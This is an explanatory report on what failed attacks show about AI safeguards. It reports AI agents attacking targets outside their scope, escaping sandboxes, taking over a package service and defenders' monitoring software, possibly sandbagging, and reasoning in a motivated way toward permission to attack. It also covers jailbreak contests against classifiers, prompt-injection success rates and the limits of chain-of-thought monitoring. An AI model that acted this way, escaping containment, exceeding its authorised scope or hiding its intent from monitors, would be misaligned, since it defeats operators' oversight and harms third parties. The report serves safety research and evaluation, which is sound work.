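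The added information did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued to attack or prepare to attack in all 25 runs. The model gave sensible answers when the researchers stopped to ask. After only about four additions, most of its answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of the 25 runs. Three is still too many, but the result suggests that this model's conduct depended more on the summary's instructions than on what the model could say about the facts. The written rules in Anthropic's Siren tests had a similar effect.

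AISI then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorised target, and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. It also examined the reasons the models gave for not trying.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
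| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models with zeros at the bottom held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be impractical, so it might attack if it had better tools or an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, so its restraint in real work depends on whether it would reason the same way there.

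Evaluation awareness makes it hard to tell why an agent held back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it far more often and attacked far less. They may have become better behaved or better at spotting this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. The same doubt applies to any log that shows no attack if the model suspected it was being watched.

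A model that is aware of a test doesn't necessarily hold back, though. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Its suspicion may even have made it more willing to attack, since an attack on a fake project harms nobody. A model that thinks somebody is testing its conduct may instead attack less. Both would count as aware of a test, so a single figure such as 96% doesn't show whether awareness would make a model attack more or less.

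The replays are only indirect evidence on this point. They changed what Mythos 5 knew about its target, so they don't show how it would have behaved if it had been sure that somebody was testing its conduct. Mythos 5 is also older than the model with the 96% figure. The replays do show that a model can state a fact correctly when asked and then act as if it were false, so what it writes about being in a test is a poor guide to whether it is holding back.

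### Days of visible effort

The July break-in is good evidence against the idea that agents generally hold back. The agents spent about four days trying to regain administrator rights on OpenAI's package service, and they succeeded. AISI describes another persistent model, in a hacking evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

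These agents clearly tried, but they were trying to get a good score, and nothing in their situation rewarded failure. An agent that tries hard to capture a flag might behave differently when its task is to test the barriers around itself. The investigators' transcripts also came mostly from agents that used the message board, so any that quietly held back could easily be missing. The incident therefore shows that many agents don't hold back when pursuing a goal, but it can't show how many others did.

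Visible effort is weaker evidence that an agent is really trying when that effort is easy to fake. A sandbagging agent can spend a day on routes it knows to be useless. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is sandbagging, and it then keeps going for a whole day. If 90% of sincere agents and 60% of sandbagging ones would do that, the chance that it is sandbagging falls only to about 7%.

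Now suppose the agent takes full control of its own machine before the next barrier stops it, as one of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July. If 30% of sincere agents would manage this, but only 3% of sandbagging agents would let anyone see them do it, the chance that the agent is sandbagging falls to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why effort is most convincing when it reveals an ability that a sandbagging agent would want to hide.

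An agent's effort on other tasks is much weaker evidence that it isn't holding back. Oak did as well as it could on general tests and held back only on hacking exercises, so testers who saw it work hard on everything else would have been wrongly reassured.

### What written reasoning can settle

If an agent writes that it is going to fail on purpose and then fails, we can be fairly sure the failure was deliberate. A failure is harder to interpret when the agent's reasoning mentions no such plan, because the conclusion depends on how likely the agent was to write a plan down if it had one.

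*Monitorability Is Trainable (2026)* distinguishes three ways that reading a model's reasoning can go wrong. The reasoning may leave out what the reader needs, the reader may be unable to understand it, or the reasoning may be clear and the reader may still draw the wrong conclusion. Omission is the worst of these when someone is trying to interpret a failed attack, because even a better reader can't recover a plan the agent never wrote down.

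Models are also becoming better able to reason without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested before could do this only for problems that take up to about six minutes. Deciding to run the wrong command surely takes less thought than that. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

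The reasoning is still worth reading. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than its earlier models' but remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out particular things when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Still, the finding suggests that a long attack is more informative than a short one, because an agent with something to hide has more chances to reveal it.

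A model's reasoning can also be biased, which more text would not fix. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers often contained bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of the answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human developers keep one. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any of the models, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5 and suspect that its training rewarded conclusions that let it finish its tasks.

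An agent with a tendency to fail could use the same kind of reasoning to justify holding back. In the billing test, it might write that the open copy is probably out of date, or that the nearby folder is outside the exercise, and move on. A reader would see an ordinary mistake. Questioning the agent afterwards might not help much either, since most of the models in the replays said the attack would harm a real person and often went ahead anyway.

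## Attackers that miss a way in

In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL published a scrambled message and offered a prize to the first person who could recover the original. Nobody won, but cryptographers have broken FEAL repeatedly by other methods, and everyone now agrees that it was badly flawed. Bruce Schneier tells the story in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" (1998), an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He was writing about people, but much of the essay applies to any attacker that is honestly trying, including an AI agent.

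A willing attacker can miss a way in because it never thinks of the right route, carries it out badly, runs out of time or money, or makes too few attempts at a route that works only occasionally. These are limits of the attacker, so they can disappear without any change to the system. For example, someone else may have the idea, a newer model may have the skill, an operator may pay for a longer run, or ten thousand agents may try at once.

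### An unclaimed prize

Schneier criticizes companies that offer a large sum to anyone who can break their product and treat the lack of a winner as proof of security. He first objects to the contest rules. Analysts of a cipher normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, but many contests hand out an encrypted file without disclosing the algorithm. He lists several ciphers that were broken within months of their designs becoming public, some after years of wide use. Their flaws had been there all along, but attackers had lacked the information that would have led them to those flaws.

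He also doubts that the entrants' hours can be added together. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may do 1,000 hours of distinct analysis, or they may all do the same 100 hours of work. The entrants may also lack the necessary skill.

The prize is often too small. Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for a good analyst in 1998. At that rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks, and the analyst may end up with nothing. Rewards can still be low. Willison (2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT that could expose a signed-in user's private data if the user opened a malicious link. The researchers who found it had to combine several weaknesses. Willison thought the $5,000 OpenAI paid them was "a bit cheap", and it would cover one week of work at Schneier's 1998 rate.

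A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that a successful attacker may not tell anyone, because someone who finds a hole during the contest might earn far more by waiting until the product ships. AI agents don't need a prize, but the other objections apply to them fairly well. Their operator's budget limits them much as a small prize limits people, and in July OpenAI's agents shared their findings with one another but not with OpenAI.

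Schneier allows for exceptions. He thought the company RSA's contests to factor large numbers were fair, because researchers already wanted to work on the problem and the prize only drew attention to it. He trusted the best-known ciphers because experts had studied them for years and failed to break them. So he treats failed attacks as evidence when the attackers are good, know the design and keep trying for a long time, but he objects that a contest rarely shows whether the attackers met these conditions.

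### Constitutional Classifiers, twice

Anthropic ran a contest in 2024 that avoided several of these problems. Nobody won, and Anthropic then ran another. The models are long out of date, but few safeguards have such a well-documented history of failed attacks.

The safeguard is a set of classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers try to get past such defences with "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model answer questions it should refuse. A *universal* jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject.

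*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first contest. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. Partial successes earned less. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model.

Anthropic usually reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The 3,000 is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. But participants counted as active after only 15 queries, if at least three were blocked. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour.

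None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but the attacker had exploited a mistake in the surrounding software that let through a short stretch of text after a classifier had triggered. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but in a test of the whole system it would have to count as a breach.

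The definition of winning also matters for the other reports. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did get answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with nearly every step. That is a sensible reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but finding none is a much narrower result than blocking every attack.

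Most of the attempts were poor attacks. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them on several versions of the model. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers on, the figure was 0.5%. This comparison is good evidence for the classifiers, which seem to have stopped about 97% of the queries that would otherwise have succeeded. But a count of blocked queries would have overstated their strength, since roughly five in six queries would have failed without them.

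The version in this contest was also too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public trial of a system that was probably less restrictive, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

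The trial had more participants than the first contest but probably fewer hours, so total effort doesn't explain the different result. Faster feedback may be part of the explanation. Participants in the trial learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas for most of the first contest, participants got one round of feedback and one retry. Anthropic also announced cash prizes only on the third day.

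Luck is another possible explanation. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of collective work on average. A contest of 4,720 hours would then still end without one about 28% of the time:

e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28

The two results are compatible with both systems being equally hard to break, although the public trial doesn't prove that the first version had a vulnerability, because the systems and the questions differed.

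### Experts outside the contest

Anthropic kept improving the classifiers and paying people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions and counts a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Queries by paid attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks among them |
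|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rates fall steadily, but the last one is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version were as easy to break as the previous generation, attackers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, since Cunningham and colleagues also found gains on recorded attacks, but the contest alone is modest evidence for it.

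More than half a million queries to the third version produced no universal jailbreak in the contest. Experts working outside the contest then found some, although Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The contest's attackers were trying and were earning money, but they were short of skill or ideas, and more queries from the same people might not have made up for that. The final version's clean record comes from the same kind of contest.

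The discovery times lead to a similar conclusion. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation estimated that they had spent an average of 27 hours on each. Participants in the first contest spent an average of about 26 hours each, so some of them must have spent at least as long without success. The totals in the thousands of hours mostly measure how many people were looking, and are much weaker evidence of whether any of them could find a universal jailbreak in a week.

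### One idea, many attackers

A larger competition in spring 2025 shows how much the outcome depends on which attacks people think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

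That comes to an average of about 900 attempts and 31 successes per participant, though the successes were unevenly spread. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked by talking to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read during its work. Someone who had tested only direct conversation would have seen attacks fail in more than nine sessions out of ten, and might have concluded that these agents were fairly robust.

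Attacks that worked on the sturdier models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and one simple attack got three of Google's models to break their rules in 45% to 58% of the jobs. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt worked in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had broken their rules in nearly all of the jobs. This is roughly what repetition would produce, since a 40% chance of success per try becomes more than 99% over ten independent tries. Because the organisers chose attacks they knew to be good, the figures describe an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. Once somebody publishes such a collection, though, a beginner can use it.

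Even if many agents never think of a way in, that is weak evidence that the next one won't. Agents that communicate can also learn a route from each other before it is published. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and according to OpenAI, agents in separate evaluations then reproduced it. That same day, an agent confirmed that it could probably run commands on those servers but didn't, and another agent soon did.

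The same problem affects any fixed list of attacks. Adaptive attackers change their approach after seeing how a defence responds. *The Attacker Moves Second*, one of the papers covered in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), argues that such attackers have beaten defences that had passed fixed tests.

### Five and a half hours against a military network

Budget is the easiest of the four limits to measure. In the UK AI Security Institute's container tests, agents with more tokens escaped more often. But some attackers run out of things to try long before they run out of budget, and the system may still have a way in that they missed.

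Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) come close to this conclusion in *Synthetic APTs*. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-backed hacking groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The agents attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. In every run, another AI agent defended the network, with a 30-minute head start to tighten its security. The attacker then had about five and a half hours.

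All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and in eight of them the attackers took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to send commands. All ten attacks on the military network failed or ended in stalemate. Neither the choice of hacking group nor the choice between two defending models affected the results.

The company network serves as a rough baseline. The same model, with the same time and the same sort of defender, was clearly willing and able to attack there, so refusals or general incompetence can't explain the ten failures. The contrast supports Balassone and colleagues' earlier suspicion that a network's layout is a serious barrier even for the best AI attackers. A network divided into separate segments, with few connections between them, may not offer a route from the attacker's starting point to its target.

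They go further and say that longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had exhausted the viable routes and kept repeating the same scans. This is less convincing, because an agent that has run out of ideas also repeats itself, even when there is a route it hasn't thought of. An agent as forgetful as some of those that Deng and colleagues studied might well repeat its scans while a viable route remained. The repetition is good evidence that more time would not have helped *this* agent, but it doesn't show whether more time would have helped a different one.

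In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent took over a military-grade network completely, though it needed about 48 hours in total, compared with four for a company network. If the two military networks were similar, at least one route existed before the defenders got to work. Either the defenders closed that route, five and a half hours was too short, or the attackers happened to miss it. The times aren't strictly comparable, since taking over a whole network is harder than taking over the three machines that would have counted as a success in the later study. Still, the layout of the earlier network slowed the attacker but did not keep it out.

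All ten failures also came from a single model. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Several of the researchers work for the companies that supplied the agents and the networks, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias the result.

### From "so far" to "won't work"

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested whether a virtual machine could hold GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in hacking, and the model got out. Many people had treated virtual machines as a much more solid boundary than containers. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough" for a modern agent with such skills because it has "too much attack surface", meaning too many parts that an attacker can interact with.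 Even an ordinary feature such as a display adds to the risk.

So anyone who had watched weaker agents fail against a virtual machine had learned more about those agents than about the virtual machine. In 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.5 had "so far failed to break out" of a small sandbox he was building. He called this promising, which seems about right for one model and an experimental design, though his "so far" matters because a later attempt might succeed.

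An escape may also take less skill than recent headlines suggest. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have broken out this way and attacked most networks if somebody had built the right tools around it. In his view, what happened in July surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure than they were.

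### Green on whether sandboxes are enough

Ptacek's remark is part of a wider argument about what the breakouts of 2026 prove. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to judge between two camps. Many security specialists think AI companies just need to build proper sandboxes, which the security profession already knows how to do. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems want the right things, think a sufficiently intelligent agent will escape any sandbox, so the only lasting solution is an agent that doesn't want to escape.

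Green sides with the security specialists, based on the evidence so far. He points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package service in July, it didn't fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. He also thinks OpenAI's security staff covered its products, while nobody had clear authority over the research runs where the trouble started. As a result, he says, outsiders can't tell whether the agents were too clever or the infrastructure was too weak.

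An escape from a neglected sandbox is weak evidence about what a good sandbox could do, just as a clumsy attacker's failure is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Still, the evidence for the pessimistic view has grown since July. In late September, OpenAI paused some training because an agent had reached an outside chatbot by another route. Green fairly treats this as a sign that the company still had obvious containment problems, but by then the company had good reason to be careful.

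On the longer-term question, Green is closer to the alignment researchers. A useful agent needs information, and most ways of giving it information also let something out. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate that visitors and parcels pass through all day. The walls are still useful because they force everything through the gate, much as OpenAI's network controls left the package service as the way out in July. But security then depends on inspecting the traffic, and there is far too much for people to read, so another model has to inspect it. To save money, that model will probably be less capable than the agent it guards, and the operator must "trust the lunkhead to contain the wizard". Anyone who doubts that people can build a trustworthy model should also doubt the guard, since it is a model too.

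His third argument is about agents that never break out of their sandboxes. He worries that someone will plant malicious instructions where an overly compliant agent will read them, and that the agent will pass them on to other agents through email or shared documents. Every sandbox could work perfectly while this happened, and a log of failed escapes would look excellent because no agent would have had a reason to escape.

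### Structure or repertoire

An attack may fail because the system's structure blocks that route for every attacker, however clever or well funded. It may also fail because a way through existed but was outside the attacker's repertoire. The two kinds of failure may look the same in a transcript.

When an attack fails for a structural reason, the explanation doesn't need to mention the attacker. Willison quotes a good example from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If a password never enters the sandbox, an agent can't take it out, whether it is following a malicious user, under attack from outside or improvising on its own. A hundred failed searches for the password add almost nothing to this explanation. They are mainly useful for checking that the password really is outside the sandbox.

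By contrast, saying that an agent tried everything it could think of describes only the agent. The same is true of any result that changes with the attacker, as Claude Opus 4.5's did once Marchand and colleagues told it which weakness to look for. If attackers with different ideas, tools and budgets all stop at the same point, a structural explanation becomes more likely, though they may still share a blind spot. The evidence from the military network falls between these cases, because the network's layout offers a plausible structural explanation but only one model tested it.

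Even a sound structural explanation rules out fewer attacks than it seems to. Some of the sandboxes that Willison describes keep a password outside and attach it to the agent's requests as they leave. The agent can't steal the password because it never sees it, but it can still use the account. If the account has permission to delete a customer's records, the agent in effect has that permission too. Schneier made the same point by imagining that he offered $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his shelf, and that a thief who couldn't get into the house worked out how to forge the deeds.

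Structures also change, often deliberately. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. In the billing example, a company might keep the administrator's settings on a separate machine that its agents can't reach, so every attempt to read them would fail. If someone later connected the two machines so that the agents could do more of the work, the earlier failures would still be genuine, but the barrier that caused them would be gone.

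## How failed attacks are used in safety claims

Suppose a customer asks the company with the billing software to show that its agents can't reach the administrator's settings. A count of 400 denied attempts would not be enough. The company would also have to explain why the agents failed and why it expects future agents to fail too. Firms in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out this kind of explanation in a document called a safety case.

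*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A British defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also requires a body of evidence and limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". A company that changes the application or the environment has to check whether its argument still holds.

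Google DeepMind, which published that paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing at all. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to and argues that the safeguards prevent it. A failed attack can support either case, depending on why it failed. If the agent failed because it was weak, the failure supports an inability case but is poor evidence for the safeguards. If the agent was strong, its failure may be good evidence for the safeguards but doesn't show inability. A developer who cites the same failures in both cases is probably counting them twice.

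### Five steps for misuse safeguards

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. For safeguards against misuse, AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* breaks the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
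2. List the safeguards, including any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as the results of red-teaming, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, because attackers develop new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

Failed attacks enter the argument at step 3, but step 1 determines what counts as a failure. In the first contest for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, an attempt that got answers to seven of the ten questions still counted as a failure.

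None of the five steps specifies how many failed attacks would be enough. That is probably wise, since 300 failures can be strong evidence or almost none, but it leaves much to the developer's judgement. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is "no agreed way to judge" whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies.

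### Turning attackers' time into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to connect red-team results with a decision. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The amateur has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of risk.

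Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to misuse the assistant would need answered. Red team members then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant gives. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

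The next step is to work out how much this delay would reduce the risk. Suppose an amateur with the unprotected assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the amateur reaches the same point, with the same chance of success, only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The yearly risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

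where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep going. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and what remains is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten amateurs a year start a project that requires 50 answers from an AI assistant and takes 100 days if the assistant is unprotected. Of these amateurs, 40% are willing to work that long, and those who finish have a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. Now suppose the red team needs two days to get each answer from the protected assistant. This adds 100 days, so the project takes 200. Only 5% of amateurs persist that long, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.05 a year, or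 one every twenty years.

If a tester instead spends ten days finding a trick that works on all 50 requests, the safeguards add only ten days of work, and most people who would have worked for 100 days will probably work for 110. Once somebody posts the trick online, the safeguards no longer add any time.

Failed attacks set a lower limit in this calculation on the time an attacker needs. If no tester gets an answer in 30 days, the developer learns that people like these testers usually need more than 30 days. Whether the developer then estimates 31 days or 3,000 depends on how they extend the curve beyond the test. Clymer and colleagues think extending it is hard enough that a developer should generally keep testing for as long as the assistant is in use. The approach resembles Weissman's rough lower bound on what an intruder would need to know, but it produces a number.

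The example also has an answer, of varying quality, to most of the six premises behind any argument from failed attacks.

| Premise | Support in the example safety case |
|---|---|
| Complete and genuine record | None; the case takes the test records as accurate |
| Representative attempts | Experts judge whether the requests are typical, and testers may start with the easiest |
| The attacker was trying | Testers earn a bonus for getting through and own no shares in the company |
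| The attacker was able | The developer hires skilled testers and gives them at least an amateur's resources |
| The safeguard caused the failure | Graders compare the answers with an unprotected assistant's |
| Later cases are similar | Testing continues after release, and the developer corrects problems within a month |

The developer excludes testers who own part of the company, because they gain if the product ships and so have a reason to fail. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, since people who get bored may stop trying. No comparable rule exists for an AI agent that might prefer the people running the test to trust a weak safeguard.

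Clymer and colleagues consider whether the model might behave differently in a test. They argue that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that the assistant couldn't cause large-scale harm on its own. These assumptions were reasonable in May 2025 for a chat assistant that an amateur was trying to misuse, but they wouldn't be safe for the agents of 2026, which often suspect they are being tested and have broken into another company without human help.

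The example's treatment of time is even harder to apply to agents. An amateur may need months, so the example gives the developer one month to respond to a new attack. In one of its simulations, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. At Hugging Face, agents took less than five hours to get from a foothold to full control of a production machine. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open question. The model's estimate of how long people will persist also has no obvious counterpart for agents, because their operator sets the budget and may start ten thousand of them at once.

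They describe their calculation as a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. It is probably most useful for making a developer write those inputs down. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can then say whether the testers were too weak, the requests too easy to block, or the estimate of people's patience too low, which they couldn't do with only a count of failed attacks.

### What the companies publish

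OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since July. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star" for OpenAI, which says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

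In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already recommended a way to produce evidence for such documents. It urged organisations to have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously, to check that the main protections still hold. It reasoned that a security gap can come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which looks dangerous to the person making it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's strongest models were continually testing its containment.

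Most results published so far are successful attacks. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a large exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked the barriers around its own training runs. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). That would be enough for thousands of attempts as long as the longest ones in the UK institute's container tests. OpenAI told the agents to find weaknesses and gave some of them source code and technical documents.

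The agents escaped from lightweight virtual machines and found flaws in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access. They also found ways to pass information between machines that were supposed to be isolated, though most were slow and hard to use. OpenAI patched its systems, tightened its network rules and worked with the maintainers of the affected open-source software.

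These attackers were evidently trying, and they found real holes, so a barrier that withstood them would have passed a fairly severe test. But DIGIT's account doesn't give the number of failed attempts or list the barriers that held, so readers learn very little about how strong the remaining barriers are, despite learning a lot about the holes OpenAI has closed.

Anthropic has published more about its procedure than its results. On 31 August, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run an escape check before an evaluation. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. The testers then tell it to try to get out, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise it closely, cut off internet access and, ideally, put the whole sandbox inside another one. Anthropic says it follows the same practices too.

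This test is relevant because the attacker is the model that will later run in the same sandbox. The evaluators also have to confirm that the main task has a solution, which removes one common reason for agents to try to escape. The strength of the evidence still depends on the amount of testing. If a model fails to escape in all 20 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%, and the evaluation that follows may have thousands of runs. Anthropic recommends testing "at length" for this reason but gives no figure. Testers would also have to exclude any attempts in which the model refused to attack.

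Anthropic's post gives no results from the escape checks, such as how many attempts the models made or how many sandboxes failed. Anthropic reports that a review of past internal runs found no breach of its own sandboxes, only configuration mistakes that models had used. It also says it has had models probe its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it doesn't report the results of those tests either.

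Both companies have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. Total numbers of attempts and successes would reveal much less, and without them an outsider can't calculate even a basic success rate. Outside testers can provide some of the missing information. OpenAI says the UK institute's attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse are part of an ongoing project that isn't tied to the launch of any one model.

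### When the evidence expires

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments. OpenAI had designed new network controls to keep an agent that took over one workload or service from reaching the internet. On 20 September, a configuration mistake gave a research model limited internet access. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

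The August tests may have missed the mistake, or somebody may have introduced it afterwards. DIGIT describes the escape but doesn't say which happened. If the testers missed the mistake, their failed attacks were weak evidence from the start, and OpenAI needed better attackers. If the mistake was introduced later, the failed attacks may have been good evidence about the system as it was in August, and OpenAI needed to test more often.

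Even a slow trickle of changes can wear out a good result. Suppose testers finish their work 95% sure that a sandbox has no hole, and that in any given week there is a 2% chance that a change will open one. After half a year without further tests, they should be only about 56% sure:

0.95 × 0.98^26 ≈ 0.56

Continuous testing helps a lot with holes that the attacking agents can find. If agents attack every day and have an even chance each day of finding a new hole, the hole stays open for about two days on average. A hole that these agents would never think of stays open however often they run, so frequent tests keep the evidence current but don't extend it to other kinds of holes.

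A new model has a different effect, because the system itself may be unchanged. Evidence that the old model couldn't find a way in, or wasn't inclined to, no longer applies when the new one is stronger or less obedient. A model can also change in these ways during training. OpenAI found that one model tried to probe its surroundings more often as a training run progressed, and that run helped produce the model behind most of the July attack. A reassuring test result from the first week of such a run might be out of date before the run finished.

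A patch can make earlier attacks irrelevant, whether they succeeded or failed. After OpenAI repaired the services its agents had attacked in October, rerunning the successful attacks would show only whether the repairs stopped those attacks.

Structural explanations for a failed attack, such as a password never entering the sandbox, stay valid longer because they still hold for a new model and after most patches. For evidence that goes out of date sooner, Clymer and colleagues forecast risk only one month ahead, so the developer has to keep updating its estimate.

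### Near misses

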